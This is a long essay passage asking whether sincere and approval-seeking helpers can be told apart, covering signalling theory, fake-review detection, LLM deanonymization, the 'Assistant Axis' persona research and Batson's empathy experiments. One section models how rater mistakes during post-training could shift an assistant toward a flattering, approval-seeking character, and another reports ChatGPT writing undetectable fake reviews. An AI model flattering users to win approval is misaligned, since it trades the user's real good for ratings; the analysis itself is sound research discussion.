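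To infer from an act of help that the helper cares, an observer needs evidence that the help took place and good evidence that the helper expected nothing in return. Forum answers rarely provide the second. Helpers can see the vote count before writing, and even on Usenet, which had no votes, people signed their answers. An answer from an account created just to post it and never used again would be better evidence than Ben's, though the writer may still have enjoyed writing it.

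### Do honest signals have to be costly?

The common summary of signalling theory, that honest signals must burden the signaller, comes mainly from the biologist Amotz Zahavi. His handicap principle holds that a signal is believable because it is a burden. On this view, a peacock's train shows that the bird is strong because a weak bird couldn't survive with it. If the same were true of help, help that takes little effort could never be evidence of anything.

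Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, show that whether a signal stays honest depends on how a sender's costs and benefits would change if the sender exaggerated. The costs an honest sender bears don't affect this, so the slogan that honest signals must be costly is wrong.

One of their examples is a chick begging for food. The chick would always like more than its parent wants to give. Let *z* be the amount it asks for, *B*(*z*) the benefit of getting that amount, and *ẑ* the amount that the parent would want to give if it knew the chick's true condition, *q*. Begging is honest if the chick does best by asking for exactly *ẑ*. To find out when this happens, Számadó and colleagues add a trade-off function *F* to the benefit and work out every form of *F* that has this effect. Close to *ẑ*, it must look like this:

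*F*(*q*, *z*) = *D*(*q*) − *B*′(*ẑ*)(*z* − *ẑ*) − (½*B*″(*ẑ*) + *ε*)(*z* − *ẑ*)² + …

The middle term cancels the chick's gain from asking for slightly more. The squared term, with *ε* greater than zero, leaves the chick worse off if it asks for slightly more or less than *ẑ*. *D*(*q*) is the effect of begging on an honest chick's fitness. It doesn't depend on *z*, so changing it shifts the chick's fitness by the same amount whatever the chick asks for and can't affect which request is best. Honest begging can therefore lower the chick's fitness, leave it unchanged, or raise it. If fitness is the product of survival and reproduction instead of their sum, the terms depend on each other, but honest signals can still leave fitness unchanged or raise it.

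The evidence from animals also fits the slogan badly. A peacock's train doesn't hinder its movement, and males with longer trains take off faster than males with shorter ones. Chicks use much less energy on begging calls than biologists had often assumed. Számadó and colleagues note that their own result describes honest signalling once it is established, and can't show that a population will ever reach that state.

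In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), Számadó, Samu and Takács tested the two ideas on 196 students in Budapest. Senders in a computer game were randomly high or low quality and could send a strong or a weak signal. Receivers wanted to give a prize worth 1,200 forints only to high-quality senders, but every sender wanted it. In one version, high-quality senders paid 100 forints for either signal and low-quality senders paid nothing. The handicap principle predicts honesty in this version because high-quality senders pay for the strong signal. In another version, high-quality senders received money for either signal, but 200 forints less for the strong one. Low-quality senders had to pay 1,500 forints for the strong signal, more than the prize was worth.

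The difference between the two types of sender affected honesty far more than the price high-quality senders paid did. Honesty was very high even when high-quality senders earned money from the strong signal. The result shows that people can learn to trust a signal that costs an honest sender nothing. It doesn't show how often such differences between senders exist outside the laboratory, because the students played for small sums under rules the experimenters had explained.

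Help that takes no effort can also be an honest signal in the model of Barclay and colleagues. Suppose that strict consumer laws cut the engineer's profit from selling an unneeded boiler from 1.5 to 0.2. Engineers now do an honest repair unless their ratio is below −0.4. If answering takes no effort, everyone with a ratio above about −0.33 answers, and the reader can safely trust them all to be honest. But indifferent engineers answer too, so the reader learns how the engineer will behave under these laws and very little about whether the engineer cares. If the laws lapsed and the profit returned to 1.5, the indifferent engineers would cheat.

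### Why a correct answer is better evidence of skill

A signal reveals whichever quality makes it easier to send. Correct technical answers are much easier to give for people who know the subject. Lakhani and von Hippel report that Apache helpers who knew the answer from general expertise took 3.2 minutes on average to answer. Before asking, 79% of ordinary askers had consulted Apache's list of frequently asked questions, for an average of 39 minutes, and 39% had consulted books, for an average of 140 minutes.

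The people who answered most were also the most skilled. Among frequent helpers, 81% had modified Apache's own source code, compared with 46% of other helpers and 22% of ordinary askers. Answering took the frequent helpers little effort, and it was good evidence of their skill.

A correct answer can be evidence of skill without being evidence of motive, as the *likelihood ratio* shows. This ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is on one hypothesis than on another. Suppose an expert who replies to the boiler question gets it right nine times out of ten, while someone guessing gets it right once in ten. The ratio is nine, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that the helper is an expert by nine. Ana and Ben are both experts, so the ratio between them is 1, and the same answer doesn't change the odds that the helper cares.

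The answer also carries information about the boiler, and the small effort of writing it does little to make that information less reliable. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, generated thousands of random games in which one player could send free messages to another about the state of the world. The more often the two players agreed about which actions were better, the larger the share of games in which informative messages could persist. Messages could carry information even when the players' preferences were completely opposed, but only in rare games. Ben and his reader both want the boiler to work, so his advice is worth following even though he gives it for votes.

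A helper's skill can also become hard to see. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding work on Freelancer.com, a site where people apply for one-off jobs. Before language models were common, able workers tended to put more effort into tailoring their proposals to the job. A proposal that was one standard deviation more tailored improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the price by $26, when bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailored proposals fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would complete the job.

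In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found a similar change when the site gave some workers a tool for writing cover letters. The correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which employers could learn nothing from written applications. The most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before, and the least able fifth 14% more often.

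Applications had always been fairly easy for able workers to write, and they stopped being good evidence of ability when they became easy for everyone else. The same can happen to technical answers now that anyone can paste a question into a chatbot. Chatbots make much less difference to what the answers show about motive, because writing a good answer was already about as easy for Ben as for Ana.

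### Costly help and the size of the prize

Making a large sacrifice to help someone doesn't always show concern. The bound depends on *c* − *p*, the sacrifice minus the reward, so a large sacrifice proves little if the reward is just as large, and conspicuous generosity can bring very large rewards.

Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, model a group in which some members are stronger or more skilled than others. Anyone can provide something useful to the whole group, such as meat or protection from attackers, but it costs a capable member *c* and a less capable member a larger amount, *c*′. The others want capable allies, so they choose at random among the people who have helped. If *s* is the value of one alliance and *f* is the share of capable members, then each helper can expect alliances worth *s* ÷ *f* when only capable members help. Help reveals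 ability as long as

*c*′ > *s* ÷ *f* > *c*.

For example, suppose a quarter of the group is capable and an alliance is worth 1, so that the prize is 4. If a capable member loses 2 by helping and anyone else loses 6, only capable members help. If the value of an alliance doubles, the prize becomes 8, which is more than the 6 that less capable members lose, so they have a reason to help too. Helping then no longer separates the two types, even though each member loses as much by helping as before.

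Neither type of member in this model cares about anyone. The capable members feed or defend the group because it wins them allies, and the others don't because helping would be too demanding for them. By the definitions used here, all the helpers are performed helpers, even though their help is demanding and benefits the group. Gintis and colleagues do allow that the hidden quality might be a generous disposition, in which case demanding help could reveal it. An observer who sees only how demanding the help is can't tell whether the helper is generous or strong.

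People sometimes show off strength in ways that help nobody. Some Meriam men, for example, spear fish, which takes great skill but provides little food. Gintis and colleagues offer several reasons why people might show off by helping instead. Someone who is good at providing for the group may also be good at providing for an ally, and people may prefer allies who have helped them. Helping also attracts a larger audience, because more people will turn up for free meat than for a display of strength.

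Online help can serve the same purpose. Some Apache users told Lakhani and von Hippel about helpers who wanted to be known as *the* expert on one part of the program. These helpers would rush to answer every question about it and comment on other people's answers in a way that seemed cooperative but showed who knew more. The researchers found no sign of this in their small sample, where nobody's answers clustered by subject. If such helpers exist, they may put in more hours than almost anyone else on the forum.

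Helping can bring a larger reward to people who plan to cheat than to people who plan to be honest. In an experiment by Gambetta and Przepiorka, being generous cost a participant £2.50. Some participants knew that a stranger would later decide whether to trust them, and that they could show the stranger what they had done. Someone who planned to repay that trust would gain £4 from it, so generosity was worth the money only if it brought at least a 63% chance of being trusted. Someone who planned to keep everything would gain £8, so they needed a chance of just over 31%. If generosity had cost more, the first to be put off would have been those who used it to win trust but planned to repay that trust.

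Even when help separates people perfectly, it does not show whether the helper feels warmth. In the model of Barclay and colleagues, *w* comes from what they call a stake, meaning that one person values another because their own prospects depend on the other's. A Martu hunter has a stake in the women who camp with her because a larger group is safer. Barclay and colleagues assume that such dependence usually produces real warmth, and perhaps it does, but their calculation gives the same result if the hunter feels nothing and merely needs company.

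Ben has a stake of this kind in his customers, since people who are well and have money are more likely to pay for repairs. He might make a real sacrifice to keep one of them in business, and that would pass the test in the model. Ana would make a similar sacrifice for a reader whose fortunes have no effect on hers. She would still make it for a customer who was moving abroad and had no friends in town to tell, but Ben would not.

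## Can a language model tell sincere from performed helpers by their text?

Ana and Ben gave the same answer about the boiler, but over a year on the forum their posts would probably differ a little. A difference too small to notice in one post can be enough to tell two people apart over many. So it matters how small the difference is and how many posts a reader can trace to one person.

### How small differences add up

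A post's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the post is from a sincere helper than from a performed one. Each post multiplies the odds that its author is sincere by this ratio. For several posts by the same author, you can multiply the ratios together if the posts are independent, meaning that once you know which kind of helper wrote them, reading one post doesn't help you predict the next.

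Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1.05 per post, and the chance that the author is sincere starts at 50%. One post raises it to 51.2%, a change too small to notice. A hundred posts multiply the odds by 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, and raise the chance to over 99%.

An average ratio of 1.05 per post reflects a bigger difference between helpers than it seems to, because some of a sincere helper's posts are evidence against sincerity. Suppose Ana asks whether the repair worked in a third of her posts, and Ben asks in a fifth of his. A post with the question has a ratio of 1.67, and a post without it has a ratio of 0.83. Over a long run of Ana's posts, the geometric mean of these ratios is 1.05. If the two rates were 21% and 20%, a post with the question would still have a ratio of 1.05, but the posts without it would nearly cancel the effect. A hundred of Ana's posts would then typically multiply the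 odds by only 1.03.

Real posts aren't independent either, because people have habits. If Ben's old boss taught him always to ask whether the repair worked, his first ten posts show the habit and the next ninety add very little. So a hundred posts by one person provide less evidence than a hundred independent ones, perhaps far less.

### Does training data keep an author's posts together?

A forum user can open Ben's profile and read everything he has written. A model in pretraining reads individual documents, and a forum page is usually a single thread with a post or two from each of several people. Ana's hundred answers are on a hundred pages, which developers normally shuffle among billions of others. Some cleaning methods also remove usernames. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often a model sees many posts by one helper together. This is most likely to happen with personal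 blogs, which supply over a fifth of the web text in *Organize the Web*.

Anonymous posts can still reveal who wrote them. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model summarised each person's posts with names and links removed, and an AI agent with web search then identified 226 of the users correctly and named the wrong person 25 times. These users had linked their professional profiles to their accounts, so they were probably easier to find than people who wanted to stay hidden. Matching Reddit users across different film forums was much harder. When the researchers required 99% of the matches to be right, their method found only 2.8% of the users.

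That agent had a summary of a person's whole history and instructions to find a name. Pretraining, by contrast, only rewards better predictions of the document at hand. If the document contains one answer, and Ana and Ben would have written it in the same words, knowing which of them wrote it doesn't improve the prediction. Telling them apart helps only where an author's earlier writing helps predict their later writing, as in a long thread, a mailing-list archive or a blog.

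### Traces of lying

Most research on hidden motives in text is about lies. *Are computers effective lie detectors?* pools 44 studies in which software counted verbal signs of deception, and covers 79 such signs. It reports that liars expressed more negative emotion than people telling the truth, distanced themselves more from events and used fewer words about what they had seen, heard or felt, but did not sound less certain. The overall effect was small, and it varied with the kind of event and how motivated the liar was.

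Software can do much better than people at the narrow task of spotting fake hotel reviews. For *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination* (2011), Ott, Choi and colleagues paid 400 online workers a dollar each to imagine that they worked in a hotel's marketing department and write a glowing review as if they were guests. The researchers mixed these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. Three students who judged 160 of the reviews were right 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% of the time. A program that learned from single words, word pairs and psychological word categories was right 89.8% of the time on hotels it hadn't trained on.

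Real guests wrote more about the physical place, using words like "bathroom", "floor" and "small". The invented reviews used more superlatives and mentioned husbands and vacations more often. Their writers also said "I" more often and used fewer negative words than real guests, the opposite of what earlier studies of lying had found. Ott and colleagues attribute this to the writers' task of sounding like delighted customers.

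The program had learned to recognise people describing a hotel they had never visited. Ben has seen hundreds of leaking boilers, and his answers contain the kind of concrete detail that the hotel writers lacked.

Even for lies, the result did not generalize well. In *What Yelp Fake Review Filter Might Be Doing?*, Mukherjee, Venkataraman and colleagues (2013) tried the same method on reviews from Yelp, which sets aside reviews its filter flags as suspicious. Accuracy fell to about 68% because the suspicious reviews used much the same words as the others. Using information about how the reviewers behaved on the site gave 86% accuracy. But the labels came from Yelp's secret filter, so the researchers may partly have been reconstructing a filter that already relied on behaviour.

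Writers who know what readers look for can also imitate it. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT write 25 product reviews, telling it to add occasional typos and to include a minor criticism in the four-star ones. They mixed these with 25 real reviews and asked 300 people in the UK to tell the two kinds apart. The participants were right 50.8% of the time, which is about chance, and language models did no better.

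### Traces of motive in honest text

Paid endorsements are closer to Ben's case, because someone paid to praise a product may still mean it. Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, collected over 100 million Twitter posts about 268 brands. They trained a program to tell posts labelled as advertisements from posts that looked like ordinary conversation, and it correctly classified 90.5% of the held-back test posts. They then used it on the remaining unlabelled posts and estimated that 96% of all sponsored posts carried no label. People did worse than the program, as 34% of survey respondents failed to recognise real advertisements as sponsored when the labels were removed.

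These figures assume that unlabelled advertisements read like labelled ones, which the data cannot test. The program's task was also easier than it would be with Ana and Ben. Brands often give influencers phrases to include, and marketing guides recommend telling influencers to avoid negative language, so the program was partly recognising a script, which Ben does not have.

Payment can also change what people write when there is no script. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* reports that after a review site suddenly began paying its reviewers, its reviews became significantly more positive compared with Amazon's over the same period. *Incentive Provision and Pro-Social Behaviors* (2017) measured reviews' style and quality and found changes consistent with "crowding out", in which a reward displaces people's own wish to contribute. The effect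 of payment may also last. NUS Computing, the computing school of the National University of Singapore, describes research in which people who had been paid for reviews later wrote worse unpaid ones.

This is the best evidence against the premise that motive leaves almost no trace, because none of these reviewers had to lie. But a shift in the average of thousands of reviews may be far too small to identify one reviewer's motive. Reviews also leave more room for slant than technical advice does. Two honest people can disagree about a hotel, but whether a boiler's expansion vessel has failed is a matter of fact, and an engineer who wants votes has to get it right.

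To compare these results with the figure of 1.05, each accuracy can be converted into an average likelihood ratio per text. If a judge is right with probability *a* about both kinds of text, the average is

(*a* ÷ (1 − *a*))^(2*a* − 1).

| What the judge had to tell apart | Judge | Accuracy | Average ratio per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled advertisements and ordinary tweets | Program | 90.5% | 6.2 |
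| Invented and real hotel reviews | Program | 89.8% | 5.6 |
| Reviews that Yelp's filter did and didn't set aside | Program | 67.8% | 1.3 |
| Invented and real hotel reviews | Best of three students | 61.9% | 1.1 |
| Machine-written and real product reviews | 300 people | 50.8% | 1.0 |

The conversion is rough, especially for the students, who were much more likely to believe a fake than to doubt a real review. By the same formula, a judge of motive would need to be right only about 58% of the time to reach 1.05 per post. Some program could very likely meet that low standard on at least one forum. But none of these studies tested whether anyone could sort honest, correct answers by their writers' motives.

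Researchers could test this with the Stack Overflow users who changed jobs, by training a program to predict from the answers they wrote before finding work who would stop answering afterwards. Success would show that career motives leave traces in honest technical writing. It wouldn't isolate concern for the asker, because a sincere helper may also stop when a new job takes up their evenings.

### Moments in a thread that could give motive away

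A helper's response to a late follow-up question should reveal more than their first answer. Suppose the person with the boiler returns three weeks later to say that the pressure is dropping again. The thread has left the front page, and hardly anyone will see another reply or vote on it. Replying takes Ana two minutes, which is worth it to her if she cares even slightly. Ben has much less reason to reply, unless he expects the thread to turn up in local searches. Whether a helper replies is good evidence of whether they care, because most of the reward is gone but the effort is still small.

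Admitting an error is weaker evidence. If another user has already pointed out a mistake, correcting it protects the helper's reputation, so Ana and Ben both do it. If Ana comes back to correct a mistake that nobody had noticed, that is better evidence that she cares, but Ben might do the same because he is afraid that someone will notice later.

People who don't know the answer to a question on a public forum usually don't post, whatever their motives, so "I don't know" is probably weak evidence of sincerity there, even when bluffing would earn votes. It should be better evidence in a one-to-one exchange, where the helper has to say something and a confident guess would please the other person.

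Advising against one's own product may be the most revealing sign, at least in a single post, because a seller under a brand's instructions would rarely do it. But the text has to show that the writer sells the product, or the advice looks like anyone else's. Sellers also know that a little candour earns trust, and ChatGPT readily produced the minor criticisms in Meng and colleagues' invented reviews. A seller who admits that the casing scratches easily gives up much less than one who tells a reader not to buy.

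No study seems to have measured how well any of these moments predict a helper's motive. Web text also often lacks the details needed to interpret them. A copied page may show a late reply without its date, or a correction without the edit history that would show whether anyone asked for it.

### What models can infer about writers

Language models can infer facts about writers that the writers never stated. Agarwalla and Sayer (2026), in *Hidden Signals in Language*, used small models to guess people's gender, country and personality type from Reddit comments. The models often beat a naive guess, though the results varied a lot between communities. The findings suggest that larger models can probably infer more. Motive may be harder to infer than these traits, because performed helpers earn votes by writing what sincere ones would write, while writers have no such incentive to sound like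 they come from another country.

Models can also reason about motives that someone tells them about. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave models short scenarios in which somebody recommended a product, varying how close that person was to the listener and how much they would earn. The benchmark was a mathematical model in which a speaker weighs the listener's reward *R*ʟ against their own reward *R*ₛ:

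*λR*ʟ + (1 − *λ*)*R*ₛ.

*λ* ranges from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. It measures the same thing as the welfare trade-off ratio, which equals *λ* ÷ (1 − *λ*). The best models' trust in recommendations varied in much the same way as people's, with correlations above 0.9.

The models did far worse with transcripts of 300 real YouTube sponsorships. They rated each product's quality, how trustworthy the channel was and how much it gained from the deal, but their ratings of quality barely reflected the other two. The correlation with the benchmark was below 0.2. Adding a sentence that asked the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlation to 0.31 at best. Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024, such as GPT-4o, on this task, and newer ones may well do better. The seller's motive was also fairly plain in the experiment, since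 every transcript was an advertisement, while Ben's answer gives a model much less evidence of motive.

A model might also lean towards one reading of a helper before it has any evidence. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) compares people's ratings of four kinds of motive in a scenario with ratings from Google's Gemma 4 12B and four Claude models that simulated the respondents. If the bias it describes extends to forum helpers, models may start with odds that favour a sincere helper like Ana, even where the facts fit Ben equally well. But a model that is too generous about people's stated motives may also have learned a polished version of caring from people who wanted to look good.

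### A direction for the Assistant inside the network

Researchers can also look inside a model for the character it plays. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026) had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles, from consultant and tutor to ghost and pirate. For each role, they combined five instructions with 240 questions and kept the replies in which the model played the part. They then averaged the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while writing, to get one vector, or long list of numbers, for each role.

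In all three models, these vectors differed most in a similar way, with roles like reviewer, evaluator and consultant at one end, near the model's usual Assistant, and fantastical or theatrical roles at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the usual Assistant minus the average across the other roles. Pushing a model's activations towards the Assistant end made it less likely to comply when someone asked it to play a harmful character. Pushing them the other way made it more likely to claim a human life story or speak like a mystic.

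To find out whether post-training had created this direction, Lu and colleagues took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the same models before post-training. These pretrained models don't hold conversations, so the researchers gave them openings to complete, such as "My job is to". With the direction added, the models more often continued as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and more often completed "I would describe myself as" by calling themselves friendly, kind or helpful. So the direction already exists in pretrained models, close to helpful human roles, and post-training builds on it.

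This supports the claim that an assistant's character comes partly from people in the pretraining text, but it doesn't show any division between sincere and performed helpers. A therapist may or may not care about a client, and Ben would readily describe himself as friendly, kind and helpful. For Llama, the five traits closest to the usual Assistant were strategic, patient, diplomatic, generous and supportive, which fit both Ana and Ben.

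Another dimension of Qwen's vectors looks more promising, with caregiver, counselor and healer at one end and spy, saboteur and smuggler at the other. But these roles differ in what people do as well as why they do it. The usual Assistant was also far from both ends of this dimension, as it was on every other major dimension except the one that led to the axis.

A better test would use two roles that give the same help, such as an engineer who answers for votes and an engineer who answers because he remembers being cold. Their vectors would probably differ because the instructions state their motives. It would be more informative to test which of the two the usual Assistant resembles when it gives the same answer, and whether that resemblance predicts what it does when winning approval conflicts with the user's good.

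Lu and colleagues also found that the Assistant character is not very stable. In long conversations about coding or writing, models stayed close to it, but drifted away when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. Drifting made harmful replies more likely, though many of the other characters were harmless. A motive that post-training instilled in the Assistant might therefore have less influence in a conversation with someone in distress, where it would matter a great deal.

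### What post-training does when both characters behave alike

According to the persona selection model, post-training reweights characters by how well they predict the replies that developers reward. The arithmetic is the same as for forum posts, with a training episode in place of each post. Suppose there is a 70% chance after pretraining that the Assistant is a sincere helper and a 30% chance that it is a performed one. If both would give the rewarded reply equally often, every episode has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the chance that the Assistant is sincere is still 70% after a million episodes.

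The people or programs rating the replies may make small mistakes that favour the performed helper. For instance, when a user shares a weak business plan, a rater might prefer warm praise to a frank warning. A character that only wants approval gives whatever reply the rater likes best. A sincere helper gives the reply that would do the user the most good, and is rated lower whenever the rater misjudges which reply that is. Rating mistakes will therefore tend to favour the performed helper instead of cancelling out.

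With a ratio of 0.98 per episode, the calculation is

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.041,

so 200 episodes take the chance of a sincere helper from 70% to about 4%. It falls below one half after only 42. The mistakes don't have to be spread evenly, either. If raters judged 192 episodes perfectly and the other eight had a ratio of 0.6, the result would be almost the same.

Episodes that slightly favored the sincere helper would have just as strong an effect. At 1.02 per episode, the same 200 episodes would raise the chance that the helper is sincere from 70% to over 99%. Episodes where the two characters behave very differently matter most. One reply that a sincere helper is 20 times as likely to give as a performed one would offset about 148 episodes at 0.98.

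These figures are idealised because they treat training episodes as independent, which they are not. If raters always fall for the same kind of flattery, the model soon learns to flatter, and further examples change it less and less. Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's own replies over others, so the model often stops learning from a request once all its replies to it score equally well. Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. These factors make a collapse from 70% to 4% in 200 episodes unlikely, though developers use far more than 200.

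Training also adjusts a network's internal connections without comparing two explicit hypotheses. When a reply earns a reward, the adjustment tends to strengthen whatever produced it. If concern for the user produced the reply, training might strengthen that concern, even though a performed helper would have written the same words. Early chance differences could then grow, changing the odds even when the ratio is 1. Nobody knows how large this effect is, or whether it would more often favour Ana or Ben.

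The calculation's biggest simplification may be that it includes only two characters. A model rewarded for praising weak business plans could become an Ana who flatters because she has come to believe that people need encouragement, rather than a Ben. Her advice about the business plan would be just as bad as his, but she would still want the business to survive.

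## Does care show only when helping is costly? Evidence from people

According to the cheap-help argument, Ana, who cares about the reader, and Ben, who wants votes, will act differently once helping becomes a burden. Psychologists have spent decades trying to tell such people apart. Their best-known method kept the burden of helping the same and varied what happened to people who refused.

C. Daniel Batson, a social psychologist at the University of Kansas, developed it to test his *empathy-altruism hypothesis*, that feeling empathy for someone in need makes people want to help for that person's sake. By empathy he means warm feelings for the other person, such as sympathy and tenderness, rather than one's own distress. In *Evidence for Altruism*, Batson and Shaw (1991) define altruism as motivation whose ultimate goal is another's welfare, so anyone with this motivation is a sincere helper.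 People can be wrong about their own motives, so Batson looked at what they did.

### Taking someone else's shocks

Batson, Duncan and colleagues published the first experiment of this kind in 1981. Each of 44 female students watched what seemed to be live video of a woman called Elaine receiving electric shocks while she did a task. The video was a recording, and Elaine was acting. She appeared to find the shocks very unpleasant. After two of the ten planned rounds, the experimenter asked the student whether she would take Elaine's place.

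The researchers had varied empathy by showing each student a questionnaire in which Elaine's interests and values were either very similar to the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more for someone like themselves. They also varied how easy it was to escape. Half the students expected to watch all ten rounds, so refusing meant watching Elaine suffer through eight more. The other half expected to watch only two, so they could refuse and leave.

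| Students who agreed to take Elaine's place | Easy escape | Difficult escape |
|---|---|---|
| Low empathy | 18% | 64% |
| High empathy | 91% | 82% |

A student who only wants to stop feeling upset can do that by leaving, so she should help less when leaving is easy. Students in the low-empathy group did help less when leaving was easy, but students in the high-empathy group helped about as often either way. This is what you would expect if the high-empathy students wanted Elaine's shocks to stop, since leaving would not stop the shocks.

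Helpers faced the same shocks in all four groups, so the shocks can't explain the difference in how many students helped. When escape was difficult, high-empathy students were only 1.3 times as likely to help as low-empathy ones, so agreeing to help was poor evidence of how a student felt. When escape was easy, they were five times as likely. Each group had only 11 students, so these ratios are rough, but Batson and Shaw report the same general pattern across more than half a dozen experiments with this design.

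### Could the helpers still have been selfish?

Critics proposed several selfish motives for helping that leaving the room would not satisfy. For example, a student who feels for Elaine may want relief but expect to keep picturing her even after an easy exit. *Premature Release of the Prime*, a later chapter by Batson, addresses this objection. It reports that Eric Stocks ran two experiments that varied how easily people could mentally escape, and that both supported altruism.

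People may also have helped Elaine because they feared disapproval, since the experimenter knew who had refused. *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game* explains the idea that people help to protect their reputation, having learned that others will blame them for showing sympathy and then doing nothing. In 1986, Fultz, Batson and colleagues asked students to spend time with a lonely young woman. Some students believed that she and the experimenter would learn of a refusal, while others believed that nobody would. In two studies, students led to feel more empathy helped more, even when they believed nobody would learn of a refusal.

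That result now looks less secure. In a preregistered replication with 280 students, asking people to imagine how the woman felt had no detectable effect on how much they helped, whether or not anyone would find out. Secrecy made no detectable difference either, so the replication doesn't show that the students who helped were worried about their reputations. It suggests that the usual way of producing empathy is less reliable than it seemed in 1991.

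Guilt is harder to rule out, because people can still feel it after they leave. Batson and colleagues therefore gave participants excuses for not helping. In one study, a pledge form showed that either five or two of the previous seven people had agreed to help. Low-empathy participants helped less when most others had refused, but high-empathy participants did not. In another study, volunteers had to pass a test before they could take electric shocks in someone else's place. When the test was so hard that most people would fail, anyone who only wanted to avoid guilt could volunteer and then not try. Low-empathy participants did worse on the hard test than on the easy one, while high-empathy participants did better.

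Batson and colleagues tested whether people help because they look forward to feeling proud. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem goes away without them. Participants were told that they would be able to spare someone from shocks, then half were told that they wouldn't get the chance. In some cases the threat of shocks had also disappeared by luck. The moods of participants with high empathy improved when the person was safe, whether or not they had helped.

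The helpers might instead have wanted the pleasure of seeing the person recover. To test this, researchers told participants that someone in need had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of improving, then let them choose between hearing a second interview with that person and hearing from someone else. High-empathy participants were more interested in hearing from the person again, but their interest did not rise steadily with the chance of improvement.

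Batson and Shaw are less sure about the idea that people help to relieve the sadness that comes with empathy. They think it is probably wrong, but note that the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues interpret the evidence differently. In 1997, Cialdini and his colleagues proposed another explanation, *oneness*, in which people who feel empathy see part of themselves in the other person and so are partly helping themselves when they help.

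Making it easy to leave can't rule out oneness as the motive, because the other person still needs help. After her own January without heating, Ana may well see herself in someone whose boiler has failed. Her help would still be sincere, but her concern might not extend to people whose troubles she has never had. Oneness could also explain the 1981 experiment, because it produced empathy by making Elaine seem similar to the participants.

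Studies have found different effects of empathy on giving in the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to share with another who has no say. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* reports that imagining the other player's feelings did not make people give more. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions*, people gave away over 70% of their money after seeing images of the recipient suffering. The first study may have found no effect because a player who has merely been assigned the worse role doesn't seem to need sympathy.

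### What makes a situation revealing

Batson and Shaw illustrate their method with an office story. Suzie, who loves music, is suddenly attentive to Frank, a wealthy colleague. He can't tell whether she likes him or hopes he will take her to a concert. Then her father sends her two tickets, and she walks past Frank to invite John. Being nice to Frank is no harder than before, but Suzie no longer needs him to get to the concert.

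The same idea can be added to the earlier rule for when people help, which weighs the benefit *b*, the cost *c*, the helper's welfare trade-off ratio *w* and the private reward *p*. Let *p*₀ be how much of that reward the person would get without helping. They help when *w* × *b* + *p* − *c* is greater than *p*₀, which means that

*w* > (*c* − (*p* − *p*₀)) ÷ *b*.

For a student watching Elaine, *p* is the relief of no longer seeing her suffer. If leaving brings just as much relief, *p*₀ equals *p* and the two cancel, so only concern for Elaine can outweigh the shocks. If the student has to stay and watch, *p*₀ is close to zero, and wanting relief may be enough to make the student help.

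So help is better evidence of concern when it requires more sacrifice or brings a smaller reward, and also when the person could have got the reward some other way. The fifth premise of the cheap-help argument emphasises sacrifice, but it should instead state that sincere helpers and people who only perform concern can be told apart wherever their motives would lead them to different acts.

Batson and Shaw leave sacrifice out of their definition of altruism for two reasons. Heroes and martyrs may expect admiration in proportion to what they give up. Hugging an unhappy friend requires no sacrifice, but it can still be entirely for the friend's sake.

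Anonymity lowers the reward for helping. Behavioral Scientist's *Help You Help Me* describes an energy-saving programme that customers were four times as likely to join when others could see that they had joined as when they were offered a $25 voucher. An anonymous gift is therefore better evidence of concern than a public one, as long as the giver expects it to stay secret, which isn't always the case. Very large online donations are more likely than others to be anonymous, but the article suggests that some donors may want to avoid seeming to show off, and that friends may guess who gave the money anyway. Getting a new job can also lower the reward, as it did for Stack Overflow users who had been answering questions to impress employers.

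How people react when someone else helps first can also show whether they care, even when the reaction takes little effort. Suppose Ana and Ben are each drafting an answer to a question about a boiler when another user posts a complete one. Ana deletes her draft because the reader now has what they need. Ben posts his anyway because another person's answer earns him no votes. If a language model is trained on the thread, its training data will include Ben's redundant answer but no sign of Ana's choice.

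An easy exit is informative only if helping still has some downside for the helper. Few people would take electric shocks for fun, so a student who could leave and stayed probably cared about Elaine. If someone enjoys writing answers, an observer learns nothing from their freedom to leave, because they had no reason to leave.

### Scrolling past a question

Nobody on a forum can see who has read a question and moved on, so someone upset by the thought of a stranger's cold house can close the page without being blamed. If they answer anyway, that is some evidence that they weren't just relieving guilt or giving in to social pressure.

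In the Apache survey, a typical answer took four minutes and askers reported saving 381, so a helper could have answered with very little concern for the asker. Suppose the helper would feel guilty about ignoring the question, and avoiding that guilt is worth four minutes to them. If answering were the only way to avoid it, they would need no concern for the asker. If closing the page would remove three-quarters of the guilt, they would need to value each minute the asker saves at least (4 − 1) ÷ 381, or about 0.008, times as much as a minute of their own. If closing the page would remove all the guilt, that minimum would still be only about 0.01.

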